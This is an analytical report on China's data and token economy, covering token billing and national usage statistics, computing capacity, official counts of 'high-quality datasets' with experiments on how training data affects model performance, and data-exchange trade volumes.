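Wang Yuntao, deputy chief engineer of CAICT's AI institute, explains in *词元该如何定价？* (2026) that customers struggle to check these bills. Providers spend most of their money on chips and electricity. They save by processing many customers' requests together and by caching, which means storing the results for text the model has already read. Caching matters because a model has to read the whole conversation again before each reply. But only the provider knows how much of a request came from the cache. Wang says some providers have reused 90% of the input and charged as if they had reused 10%.

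A customer's payment may also pass through several firms. At the Guiyang fair, Liu Liehong listed computing-rental companies, model developers, data suppliers and technical service firms among the businesses in the token chain (TMTPost's *国家数据局：词元市场需求呈现爆发式增长*, 2026). If the hotel pays a platform, which then pays a developer for the model and a computing centre for the chips, all three firms record revenue, and gross output counts part of the hotel's payment more than once.

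Yuanjing, China Unicom's platform in Guiyang, has more than 230 models covering language, speech and images. Gao and Xiang report that it helped Vietnam develop a model for simultaneous interpretation, which a local AI training course has used. The model's accuracy in following instructions reportedly rose by 30%, and its real-time translation was reportedly more than 90% accurate. Gao and Xiang don't explain how China Unicom measured these figures. The number of models on a platform is a poor measure of how much customers use it, since a few models could handle nearly all the traffic.

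### How many tokens does China use?

China's daily token use rose a hundredfold during 2025, according to the National Data Administration. Two very different figures have circulated since mid-2026.

| Date | Trillion tokens a day | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | just over 1 | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 | National Data Administration |
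| March 2026 | 140 | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | 175 | "Official monitoring", as reported in the press |
| June 2026 | about 500 | CAICT |

Officials gave the figures for 2025 and March 2026 at a summit in Fuzhou in April, according to the Fujian provincial government's website. Both June figures appear in *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), by the Shanghai news site Guancha. Guancha explains that 175 trillion is the core volume that officials monitor and 500 trillion is a wider estimate covering more of the industry.

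Many reports do not separate the Administration's series from the wider count. Li Xinling (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*, divides 500 trillion by the 100 billion of early 2024 and gets 5,000-fold growth. The official June figure of 175 trillion would give 1,750-fold growth. The choice of series also affects the recent trend. Use rose by 25% between March and June if the 175 trillion continues the Administration's series, but it appears to have more than tripled if the March figure comes from that series and the June figure from the wider count.

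CAICT's comparison of its own figures is safer. Its June figure was nearly four times its December 2025 figure, according to ScienceNet's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026), a news account of a CAICT monitoring report. This implies at least 125 trillion tokens a day in December, not far above the Administration's 100 trillion. By June, CAICT's wider count was nearly three times the official one. Unless one of them changed its method, the usage that only CAICT counts must have grown extremely fast.

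China used about 21,100 trillion tokens in 2025, according to the official National Data Resources Survey published in April 2026. Liu and Liu (2026), reporters for the state broadcaster, give the same figure in *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿*. The consultancy iiMedia Research gives a slightly higher estimate of 24,619 trillion in *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026).

The annual total does not fit the daily figures very well. It averages 58 trillion tokens a day, while steady exponential growth from just over 1 trillion a day to 100 trillion would produce only about 8,000 trillion over the year, or 22 trillion a day. Either most of the increase came in the first half of 2025, rather than at a steady exponential rate, or the annual total covers more than the daily series.

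### Who counts, and what?

The Administration runs the survey, but its public announcements don't explain whether the total includes free use or companies' use of their own models.

*How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), examines where China's 140 trillion daily tokens come from. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, handles about 3 trillion a day. Chinese models account for roughly 1 trillion of these, much of it for users abroad. The big Chinese cloud platforms add more, but even together they fall far short of the total. China Telecom, one of the three national operators, processed over 120 trillion tokens in all of October 2026 (Yang, 2026, *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*). That is about 4 trillion a day, or 2% of the official June figure.

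The rest presumably comes from free chatbots and from internet companies that run AI inside their own search engines, online shops and office software. If so, many of the tokens in the national total were never sold.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An ordinary chatbot question uses about 1,000 tokens, according to Guancha. A long creative task by an education agent uses about 3.6 million, and a programming agent that runs all day uses 7 million.

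Agents use so many tokens mainly because the model rereads the record of all earlier steps at each new step. A step might be a search, a tool call or a check of the result. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of its 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The final record contains 105,000 tokens, but the model has read 2.7 million in total. A cache reduces the cost of rereading, but the reread tokens usually still count as usage.

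Agents now use most of the tokens, according to one large provider, Alibaba Cloud. An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of the company, said at the Guiyang fair that agents first used more tokens than people did in February 2026 and used five times as many by August (Xing Can, 2026, *China City News*).

Token growth is a poor guide to growth in the number of users or tasks. TechNode, reporting the 500 trillion figure, notes that it measures processing, not users or models. A company that replaces one chatbot answer with a creative task done by an agent may use 3,600 times as many tokens and still complete only one task. That task may be much more valuable, but the token count doesn't measure its value.

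### The case for tokens as an economic unit

Chinese officials want to use tokens for more than measuring traffic. Liu Liehong argues that AI services can be measured, priced, traded and settled in tokens, and that tokens carry value between data, models and computing power. In March 2026 he called them a "settlement unit" between the supply of technology and commercial demand, according to NetEase's *Token中文名定了* (2026). Wang Yuntao compares token use to electricity output, which economists use to judge the state of industry.

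Local governments have started to use the unit. Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026), a Korean-language report, describes token vouchers and token loans for small businesses. Guangdong province and the city of Hefei have built platforms that match buyers with spare computing power and models. In Guizhou, a company that buys token services can claim a subsidy of up to 500,000 yuan, according to Xing.

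Xinhua describes a rapid move from free trials to charging by use, and customers who pay by use need a count they can check. A common unit provides that count, and lets a city issue one voucher for several platforms or a firm set a monthly budget for its AI software.

Token counts are harder to compare across providers than kilowatt-hours because the length of a token varies between models. Wang writes that one model can split a sentence into several times as many tokens as another. He also cites a press test in which platforms running the same model solved a school arithmetic puzzle, and the highest token count was ten times the lowest. No authority has calibrated the meters that count the tokens.

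The value of a token varies even more than its length. Hu Jianbo, whose institute classified token services as data products, said at the fair that a million tokens may be worth only a few yuan in general conversation but ten or even hundreds of times more in medicine or finance. Liu argues that better models produce more logical and accurate output. If that is right, a hospital and a chatbot company can use the same number of tokens and get output of very different value.

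Guancha reports that representative input prices fell from 30 dollars per million tokens in the spring of 2023 to 0.07 dollars in mid-2026. However, CAICT's average across Chinese models roughly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026 (presumably also per million tokens, the usual unit). Guancha's series tracks the cheap end of the market, while CAICT's averages across models after converting their pricing to a common basis. New foreign models cost an average of 117.8 yuan on CAICT's basis.

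A simple token count can be misleading. In September 2026, Chinese models processed 65% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace but received 30% of the spending, according to Guancha. The average token from other models therefore cost more than four times as much.

Higher token use can also be a sign of worse software. In *Token消耗是衡量AI市场领导力的误导性指标*, a note for the research firm Gartner, Sun (2026) warns that token consumption doesn't reliably show business value, efficiency or sustainability. The warning also applies to subsidies. Guizhou's subsidy may help small firms try AI, but it gives them less reason to write shorter prompts or choose a cheaper model.

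As a partial remedy, CAICT has proposed its first baseline for token services: at least 55 output tokens per second, a wait of no more than 0.9 seconds for the first token and a success rate of at least 99.9%. In August 2026 the Chinese models that CAICT monitored met the speed requirement, averaging 78 tokens per second, but their average wait of 1.26 seconds was over the limit. The baseline would help customers avoid slow or unreliable providers, but it doesn't test whether the answers are right.

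Token counts also cover only some of what AI systems do with data. According to the April announcements, China used 101.34 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) for inference, or running trained models, in 2025, slightly more than it used for training. The inference data works out to about 4,800 bytes for each token counted that year, while a token of text takes up only a few bytes. So most of the data must have been images, video or sensor readings, or else never passed through a metered service.

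A token is a reasonable billing unit for one model on one platform, but it works less well for comparing models. A country's total token count measures computer activity and has no stable relation to the value of that activity.

### How much could token services have earned?

At 1 yuan per million tokens, 21,100 trillion tokens would bring in 21.1 billion yuan, or 0.3% of the data industry's 6.78 trillion yuan.

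The price is realistic for the cheap end of the market. In May 2026 China Unicom's Shanghai branch offered small start-ups renewal prices from 1 yuan per million tokens, according to the *People's Daily* (2026). China Telecom sold households 10 million tokens for 9.9 yuan a month, or 80 million for 49.9 yuan. The table applies these prices and CAICT's averages to the 2025 volume, as if customers had paid for every token.

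| Price | Yuan per million tokens | Revenue (billion yuan) | Share of the data industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, largest household package | 0.62 | 13 | 0.2% |
| China Telecom, smallest household package | 0.99 | 21 | 0.3% |
| China Unicom Shanghai, lowest renewal price | 1.00 | 21 | 0.3% |
| CAICT average, second half of 2025 | 6.80 | 143 | 2.1% |
| CAICT average, 2026 | 13.46 | 284 | 4.2% |

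The fourth row is the best upper estimate because its price comes from the right year. Actual revenue was probably well below 143 billion yuan, since free and in-house tokens bring in no direct revenue and heavy users tend to choose cheaper models. If the annual total were closer to the 8,000 trillion tokens that the daily figures suggest, revenue at the same price would be only 54 billion yuan. But some customers pay more per token used, either because they don't finish their monthly packages or because they use specialist services. Even so, token services could have made up a tenth of the data industry only if the average price had been about 32 yuan per million tokens, nearly five times CAICT's average for the period.

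Token services therefore cannot account for much of the two product groups that make up 73.6% of the industry, or for much of the industry's growth. Its output rose by 0.92 trillion yuan in 2025. Even if token sales had started the year at zero, they would account for 2% of that increase at 1 yuan per million tokens and 16% at CAICT's price.

Token services could still account for the roughly 40 billion yuan by which the industry beat its 15% growth target. They would have brought in that much at an average price of just 1.9 yuan per million tokens.

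The sum covers only token services, which officials and the institute put at the centre of their account. AI as a whole could still be a large part of the industry, because AI application companies charge for finished software, and a subscription can cost far more than the tokens it uses.

Token services may also be a fast-growing share of the data industry. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) forecasts 100,000 trillion tokens for 2026, nearly five times the 2025 total. Those tokens would be worth 100 billion yuan at 1 yuan per million, or 1.35 trillion yuan at CAICT's latest average list price. The higher amount equals almost 9% of all Chinese software revenue in 2025, which is hard to believe and suggests that most users pay far less than the average list price. Even so, token services could noticeably increase the industry's total for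 2026.

### Computing capacity

China also publishes totals for its AI computing capacity in EFLOPS, each equal to a quintillion calculations per second. The country had 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026, according to National Business Daily's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). Wen's *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (2026) reports that CAICT put the total at 2,185 a month earlier. Capacity is unlikely to have grown 12% in a month, so the two counts probably differ in scope. Such totals also depend on the precision of the calculations, because a chip can do more of them per second when each uses fewer digits.

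More than 85% of the 2,450 EFLOPS is in eight national computing hubs and three zones that plan computing and electricity together. The hubs belong to the "East Data, West Computing" project, which China launched in 2022, partly to spread development inland, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). They also include the areas around Beijing and Shanghai and the Guangdong coast, so not all of that 85% is in the west. Guizhou had 176.57 EFLOPS in late July, 98.4% of it for AI, Xinhua reports. Guizhou's capacity is about 7% of the national total.

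These totals measure what the chips could do at full speed, not what they actually do. Actual use can be far lower, as a rough calculation shows. A large language model needs about two calculations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses. If it uses 40 billion parameters for each token, processing 175 trillion tokens a day requires about 160 EFLOPS running continuously. In theory, Guizhou alone could handle the whole official June volume. The wider count of 500 trillion would require about 460 EFLOPS, or 19% of national capacity.

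The other four-fifths are not necessarily idle. Developers use many chips to train models, and chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Providers also need spare capacity for busy hours. The calculation shows only that either capacity or use could double without a change in the other.

Computing capacity shows signs of both shortage and waste. Dai Guohao, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, argues that demand for tokens is growing exponentially while computing supply grows linearly (Xing). Large internet companies are signing long contracts to secure capacity, according to Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). The average wait for a first token also rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August 2026, though CAICT attributes this partly to larger models and longer inputs.

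CAICT's study of the rental business lists mismatches between supply and demand, slow networks, and chips that don't work well together among the main constraints. Xinhua reports that the authorities want common standards for token services partly to prevent low-quality, duplicated investment. A city may have a hall full of older chips that nobody wants while a model developer elsewhere waits for newer ones. Matching platforms such as those in Guangdong and Hefei can help customers use spare chips, unless the customers' software runs only on another make.

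Electricity consumption indicates computing use better than capacity does, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. China's computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024, according to Wen. Daily token use rose a hundredfold in the same year. Comparing the two gives a better sense of the scale of growth in computing use than the token count alone, although token services must have started from a very small share of all computing, and models and chips also became more efficient.

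Building computing centres can raise the data industry's total output before anyone uses them. The official definition of the industry covers data infrastructure, so the companies that supply some of the equipment would add to its output as soon as they sold it. In June 2026 CGTN reported a government projection that investment in the national computing network and "related fields" would exceed 7 trillion yuan that year. That is more than the data industry's entire output in 2025, so "related fields" must include a great deal.

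Li Xinling reports that Qian Depei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, told a supercomputing conference in November 2026 that the field should compete on practical results as well as machine performance. Qian wants computing centres to provide useful software along with raw capacity.

Even heavy use may bring the seller only modest returns. China Telecom's monthly token volume grew 15-fold between the start of 2026 and October, while its revenue from "intelligent services" in the year to October was more than 70% higher than a year earlier. The two figures cover different periods and the services include more than tokens, but the gap is wide. The benefit to customers is even harder to see from usage records. The hotel pays for its tokens whether or not the answers help its guests, so it would have to measure the benefit another way, perhaps by checking whether the front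 desk gets fewer calls.

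## Dataset counts and training experiments: does better data improve AI?

China's main programme for supplying AI developers with training data aims to build "high-quality datasets", an official label for data that developers can use directly to train or test a model. Xinhua reports that by August 2026 the country had more than 126,000 of these datasets, totalling over 1,815 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

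Training data shapes what a model can do, so it is the most likely way for the data industry to speed up AI. The programme's totals measure only the supply of data. To find out whether better data makes better models, researchers have to train the same model on different data and compare the results.

The table shows how the official totals have grown. The June 2025 figures come from government guidelines quoted in *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026). The September figure is from *我国已建成高质量数据集总量超500PB* (Ding and Liu, 2025), and the December figures are from *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). All these figures are minimums. The March 2026 volume is calculated from Xinhua's statement that the total had risen by more than 89% since December.

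| Date | Datasets | Petabytes | Average terabytes per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 | 11 |
| September 2025 | | 500 | |
| December 2025 | 100,000 | 890 | 9 |
| March 2026 | | about 960 (implied) | |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 | 14 |

The volume of data rose by about 8% between December and March, then nearly doubled in the next five months. The number of datasets rose by only a quarter from December to August. If the older sets stayed the same size, the new ones averaged about 36 terabytes, four times the earlier average.

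The newer sets may contain more video. Some of the increase could also come from better registration. The National Institute of Data Development opened a national dataset platform for trial use on 29 April 2026. Hoffman writes that suppliers can publish datasets there and officials can monitor their construction. An organisation that listed an old dataset there could have raised the total without producing new data.

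### How a dataset earns the label

The official definition comes from China's standards committee for data, SAC/TC609, which the National Data Administration oversees. It requires that the data has been collected and processed, can be used directly for training, and effectively improves a model's performance. The "AI-Ready" standard uses similar criteria. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, it grades datasets on whether they are technically usable for training, need little further preparation and measurably improve the model.

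Official guidelines from August 2025 divide dataset building into six steps. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists them as data requirement, planning, collection, preprocessing, labelling and model validation. Suppose a wind turbine maker wants a model that finds cracks in photographs of blades. Its engineers first decide how small a crack the model must find, then plan which blades to photograph and in what light. They take the pictures and remove blurred and duplicate ones, and specialists outline every crack. Finally, the engineers train a model on the pictures and check whether it finds more cracks in photographs not used in training.

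The committee's standards include static and dynamic tests. A static test checks the data itself, for instance whether labels are accurate and records complete. A dynamic test checks whether the data improves a model, as in the last step of the turbine example. The dynamic test matters more, but its result depends on the model. Crack photographs that help a weak model may add nothing to a strong one that already recognises cracks, so a dataset could pass the dynamic test one year and fail it the next as models improve.

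Some requirements have little to do with performance. Hoffman reports that a "correct" viewpoint is one of five official dimensions of quality, and that the standards exclude content violating "socialist core values". A collection of news articles could fail on political grounds even if training on it would improve a model's knowledge.

The early totals can't have relied on these standards, because officials had already counted 35,000 high-quality datasets in June 2025, two months before the committee issued its technical documents. The SAC/TC609 (2025) status report lists four documents on high-quality datasets and explains that the committee uses technical documents for urgent or still exploratory subjects, to build consensus before it writes national standards. In September 2025, *工业高质量数据集研究报告* (China Academy of Industrial Internet, 2025) still described the concept of a high-quality industrial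 dataset as unclear and the grading standards as incomplete.

Evaluation was also unfinished in 2026. In April, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft for public comment, proposed a system in which one evaluation would be valid nationwide. The final plan, issued in June, aims to have a range of datasets validated in real applications by the end of 2028, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026). Such validation was therefore presumably not required for a dataset to be included in the 2026 count.

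The announcements of the totals don't show how many datasets have passed a dynamic test, so the safest reading of the 126,000 figure is that organisations have prepared that many collections for AI and reported them as high quality.

### Who builds the datasets, and who can use them?

The Administration and 26 ministries chose 72 lead organisations for trials in fields such as science, education and robotics, and assigned 140 dataset-building tasks (Gao). Many more organisations contribute, and CAICT names open-source platforms, specialist data companies, labelling centres and data exchanges as the main suppliers. The body that supervises central state-owned enterprises runs its own programme in ten fields, including transport and finance.

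The plan describes a system that is "physically distributed but logically centralized", so a dataset can stay on its owner's computers while the national platform lists it in a catalogue. A developer can search the catalogue but may still need the owner's permission to download a dataset, so the count includes data that is not open to every developer.

Access probably depends on what the data contains. The standards committee sorts datasets into three classes. General knowledge, from sources such as encyclopedias and internet platforms, and general industry knowledge, from academic papers and industry reports, both have low sensitivity. Specialised industry knowledge, from an organisation's internal systems, is highly sensitive. Developers can't find this last class elsewhere, and its owners have the most reason to keep it to themselves.

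In the April draft, the Administration encouraged the leading firms in each supply chain to open datasets to their industries. It also suggested trading data for other data or for the use of a model, which might suit a manufacturer that would rather have a better inspection model than cash.

According to CAICT, cleaning and labelling data is expensive, and the benefits are slow to appear and hard to see. CAICT also finds that unclear ownership and uncertain legal limits make data holders reluctant to share. Ding and Liu report that Liu Liehong has called on society to become willing to "pay for high-quality data", which suggests that many users still expect to get it free.

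Copyright also remains a difficulty. The April draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use", which could have made it easier to train on protected works. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) calls the final plan a retreat from the draft and suggests that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI.

The programme is meant for commercial developers, but Hoffman argues that it also serves social control, since public security and social credit are among its 19 sectors. Public security was already in the April draft, and officials added social credit in the final plan. A dataset that improves police software counts towards the same total as one that improves cancer diagnosis.

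### What does 1,815 petabytes amount to?

The total stock of high-quality datasets equals about 0.0035% of the 52.26 zettabytes (52.26 million petabytes) of data that China produced in 2025. CGTN's *China's data output reaches 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (2026) reports that output grew by 27.28% and made up 27.44% of the world total.

The tiny percentage compares high-quality datasets that organisations built up over time with a single year's data output, most of which nobody keeps. It isn't evidence that China is wasting its data. According to CGTN, the year's data would fill all the storage in the country's computing centres nearly 30 times. The high-quality datasets would take up about 0.1% of that storage.

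Much of the output would also be useless for training. A security camera filming an empty corridor all night produces gigabytes of data, and a server logging every request writes millions of nearly identical lines. Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026) reports that system software and AI generated 26.92 zettabytes in 2025, more than half the total, overtaking connected devices for the first time. Rising data output is therefore partly a result of using AI, so citing the whole increase as a cause of AI's growth would be circular.

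Bytes are a poor measure of training value because some types of data take up far more space than others. An hour of high-definition video takes up about 2 gigabytes, while a transcript of its speech takes up about 50 kilobytes, or 40,000 times less. The transcript may be more useful for a language model, but a model that controls a robot needs the video.

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 144 terabytes, the size of ten average datasets in the official stock. If the stock were all text, it could train more than 12,000 such models without repeating any text. Most of it must therefore be images, video, sensor readings and other bulky material.

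The totals don't show how many of the datasets developers have used. The national data survey found that China used around 100 exabytes of data for AI training in 2025, over 100 times the 0.89 exabytes in the official datasets at the end of that year. Unless developers reused the official datasets very heavily, most training data, by volume, must have come from elsewhere. The closest figure to a measure of use is for data labelling. Gao reports that trial centres in seven cities had labelled more than 85 petabytes and supported the development of 260 models. It isn't clear how much the labelled data improved the models.

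### Why developers want data that is not on the web

Language models learned mostly from public web text until demand began to catch up with supply. Forecasts of a shortage go back to 2022, when the first version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Zheng and Yang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, cite a forecast of about 2028.

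Meanwhile, website owners were restricting access to their data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used training collection, and found that within a year owners had fully restricted more than 28% of the text from C4's most actively maintained sources. Zheng and Yang describe a similar trend in China, where the big commercial platforms have built "data moats" that make it harder to collect web data cheaply.

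By August 2026, the U.S.-China Commission had judged that the leading developers had largely exhausted the open web. The forecasters were broadly right about text, but AI kept improving despite the shortage, as developers filtered their text more carefully, generated synthetic data and trained models on feedback. Villalobos and colleagues had themselves suggested synthetic data and more efficient learning as ways forward.

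Chinese developers had problems with training data before the supply from the web ran short. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, Lin (2025) describes the country's training data as insufficient, low in quality and scattered. Lin blames the business environment, regulation and limited use of government data, and proposes looser rules for training data with strict rules for model output.

The data now in demand often exists only inside organisations. A factory has recordings of its machines from before they broke down, and a hospital has scans with the diagnoses doctors later confirmed. These records can teach a model things that web text doesn't contain. CAICT reports that manufacturing, healthcare and transport already account for much of the supply of industry datasets.

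Local governments collect requests for such data. *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list from Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, includes requests for three-dimensional design files that could help a model design industrial parts, and for videos of hands handling objects, filmed from the worker's point of view. In an earlier list, the bureau sought data from telecoms equipment rooms, including close-ups of indicator lights, maintenance records and recordings of the hum from faulty equipment. Some entries require labels to be 99% accurate.

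These lists suggest that the 126,000 datasets don't yet meet developers' needs. A company that could find suitable data in the national catalogue would have little reason to ask the city for it, although some companies may be asking for datasets they know exist but whose owners won't share them. In November 2026 the *People's Daily* reported from a national meeting in Xiamen that model companies now ask whether they can get enough of the right data at high quality, rather than whether data exists at all. That is a reason to judge the programme by how well its datasets fit particular tasks, which their total size in petabytes can't measure.

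### Training the same model on different data

Controlled experiments support the claim that better data makes better models, at least in the areas researchers have tested. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They further trained separate copies of an existing Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on different selections from a pool of about 59,000 questions with worked reasoning, mostly in mathematics.

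| Selection | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, difficulty and variety | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Random | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| Variety only | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| Longest reasoning | 1,000 | 33.3% | 90.4% |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and MATH500 is a set of 500 somewhat easier ones. After training on the carefully selected examples, the model solved 15 AIME problems, compared with 11 after training on a random selection of the same size. Training on the whole pool raised the score to 16 but took 394 hours of processor time. Training on the selected examples took 7 hours, about 2% as long.

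A difference of four problems out of 30 could be partly luck, and the gap on MATH500 was just 2.4 percentage points. The results for the simpler selection rules are more instructive, because choosing for variety alone, or for the longest reasoning, did worse on AIME than choosing at random. Both rules sound sensible, and someone who only inspected the data might well have approved them. Checking a dataset without training a model on it can therefore be a poor way to predict how much it will help the model.

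Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran a similar experiment on the same Alibaba model. In the first version of *LIMO*, they report that training on 817 carefully chosen problems raised the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%, while training on 100,000 examples from an older collection lowered it to 6.5%.

That comparison overstates the small dataset's advantage. The older collection has mostly short solutions, while the 817 problems come with long, careful ones, so the model was also learning a different way of working. A fairer comparison is with a collection of 114,000 examples with long reasoning, which took the model to 50.2%. The remaining gap is about two AIME problems, but the 817 examples still did at least as well as a collection 140 times larger.

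Neither study shows that developers can do without large collections of data. The Alibaba model had already learned from about 18 trillion tokens, and Ye and colleagues argue that a few good examples work because the model already has the mathematical knowledge and only needs to learn how to use it. The model may know nothing about a subject that is missing from the web, such as the sound a particular pump makes before it fails, and might then need many more examples.

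Data also matters at the start of training. Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 180 billion tokens each and changed only the data. Their data included synthetic text, made up of web pages that a language model had rewritten in more useful forms. The model trained on this data scored up to 5.1 percentage points higher, averaged over 14 tests, than one trained on Cosmopedia, an earlier synthetic collection. It also learned up to 7.7 times faster than a model trained on ordinary web text, reaching the same level after about 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion.

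The researchers work for DatologyAI, a company that sells data selection, so they had an interest in finding a large effect. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to write the synthetic text. A developer who reuses the text can spread that computing across many models, but someone who trains a single small model may save no computing overall.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, a Chinese team (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests candidate text by adding it to the final stage of a small model's training and checking whether the model's scores improve. This takes roughly a tenth of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. The team used the method to choose examples for a filter, then filtered large collections of English and Chinese web text. A similar method could make the official dynamic test practical for more of the 126,000 datasets.

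These experiments are good evidence that the choice of data affects AI performance, often more than the quantity does. They are much weaker evidence for the official programme, because they mostly use mathematics or web text, with clear right answers or standard tests, and none uses the programme's datasets or records from factories and hospitals. The announcements of the programme's totals include no before-and-after scores for a model. Developers would learn more from a few hundred such comparisons than from another increase in petabytes.

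### Learning from feedback

Zhou Bowen's "environment as data" is the idea that models can learn from feedback while they work. It resembles reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. For example, a computer can run a program the model has written and check whether it works, so nobody has to show the model a correct program first.

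Zhou gave no evidence for his claim, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had published some the year before. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers took a model that had finished its basic training and gave it questions with answers a computer could check, but no worked solutions. Feedback alone raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the first version of the paper. That gain is larger than either gain from carefully chosen examples, though the model was much bigger and the training far longer.

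This success still depended on stored data. DeepSeek's model had first learned from nearly 15 trillion tokens, and the feedback stage needed a collection of questions and answers. That stage used the answers to mark the model's attempts, whereas a traditional dataset would have given the model solutions to imitate.

Many industrial records could be useful in the same way. A file of past machine faults with confirmed causes lets a developer test a model's diagnoses, even if the file is too small for the model to learn much about machines from it. Recorded data is also still essential where mistakes are dangerous or results are slow. A hospital can't let a model learn by trying wrong treatments on patients, and a power company can't let one experiment with the grid. Simulators can help, but someone has to build them and check them against real records.

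Large stores of raw recordings are more likely to lose value. If a model can practise in a simulator and get an immediate score, another thousand hours of similar video may add little. Investors seem to be aware of this, as China Daily reports that financing was particularly strong among data companies working on large language models, synthetic simulation and AI for robots.

Official policy is moving in the same direction. The April draft called for datasets for reinforcement learning and fuller use of the "dynamic interaction data" from people's use of models. It also described a "data flywheel", in which applications produce data that improves their underlying models. At the Xiamen meeting, officials said that data labelling was moving from simple labels to labels for each step of a process, and that experts were doing more of the work. Such labels can help a developer reward a model for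 sound reasoning as well as for the right answer.

Using an AI model produces the data needed to improve it only if someone records what happened after the model gave its advice. When a factory's AI system attributes a vibration to a worn bearing, the useful feedback is whether the mechanic found one. Years of sensor readings without that note may fill many terabytes and still not show whether the diagnosis was right.

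## Transaction records: how much data is bought and sold

Chinese organisations bought and sold more than 160 billion yuan of data in 2024, according to a National Data Administration estimate cited by CAICT. A more recent estimate is over 200 billion yuan a year. By either estimate, this trade equals only about 3% of the data industry's output. AI developers increasingly want records that only factories or hospitals have. But Ran Guo, a researcher at the Asia Society, a US non-profit, writes in its *China 5* (2026) that most private-sector data in China stays inside the organisations that hold it and is never used to train an AI model.

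### How a sale on an exchange works

A data exchange is a marketplace, usually backed by government, where sellers list data products and buyers look for them. China has about 50. The Bank of Shanghai used the Shanghai Data Exchange to buy risk indicators for lending to lorry drivers and small hauliers, many of whom have no collateral and little credit history. Jinrun, a credit information company, produced the indicators from motorway toll records, which show each vehicle's type, load, route and frequency of travel. It had obtained permission from the transport authorities to use the records. The Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO) describes the purchase in *中国のビッグデータ利活用に関する動向* (2026).

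A data exchange first checks who the buyer and seller are. The seller registers the product, and the exchange reviews where the data came from and whether the seller has the right to sell it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires any intermediary in a data sale to ask about the source, verify both parties and keep records. The exchange then lists the product. Buyers can browse the listings or post a request, and the two sides negotiate the price and the permitted uses. The exchange handles the payment and supervises the deal.

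Many data products answer queries through an interface instead of being handed over as files, so a bank could ask about one applicant's lorry and receive a score without holding the toll records. JETRO reports that exchanges must use technology that protects the underlying data and keep tamper-resistant records of transactions. It also reports that the Bank of Shanghai now has a fuller picture of its borrowers, but gives no before-and-after figures for defaults.

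In a private contract, the two firms find each other directly or through a broker or cloud marketplace, and agree their own terms. This is faster and more confidential, and the contract can fit an unusual request, but the buyer has to do its own checks. CAICT says that commercial banks began writing rules for outside data around 2016, and that careful buyers ask for proof that the data came from a lawful source and that the people concerned consented.

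Private trade in data is also much older than the exchanges. CAICT traces the credit bureau Experian back to a group of London tailors who, in 1803, began swapping information about customers who hadn't paid. In China, banks and business information services already had established suppliers long before the first exchange opened in Guiyang in 2015. Private markets can have problems too. In 2022 the competition regulator found that CNKI, which sells subscriptions to a large database of academic papers, had abused its dominant position since 2014.

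### How large is the market?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites the Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, for the estimate of over 200 billion yuan, but doesn't state the year. The estimate is probably for 2025, because Xinhua reported that companies' data sales rose 39.8% that year, which would bring 160 billion yuan to about 224 billion.

Most of the growth in sales came from a 29% rise in the number of products, while average sales per product rose by about 8%. Trade in data is growing more than twice as fast as the data industry, but it is too small to contribute much to the industry's growth. If the market did grow from 160 to 224 billion yuan, the extra 64 billion equals about 7% of the industry's growth that year.

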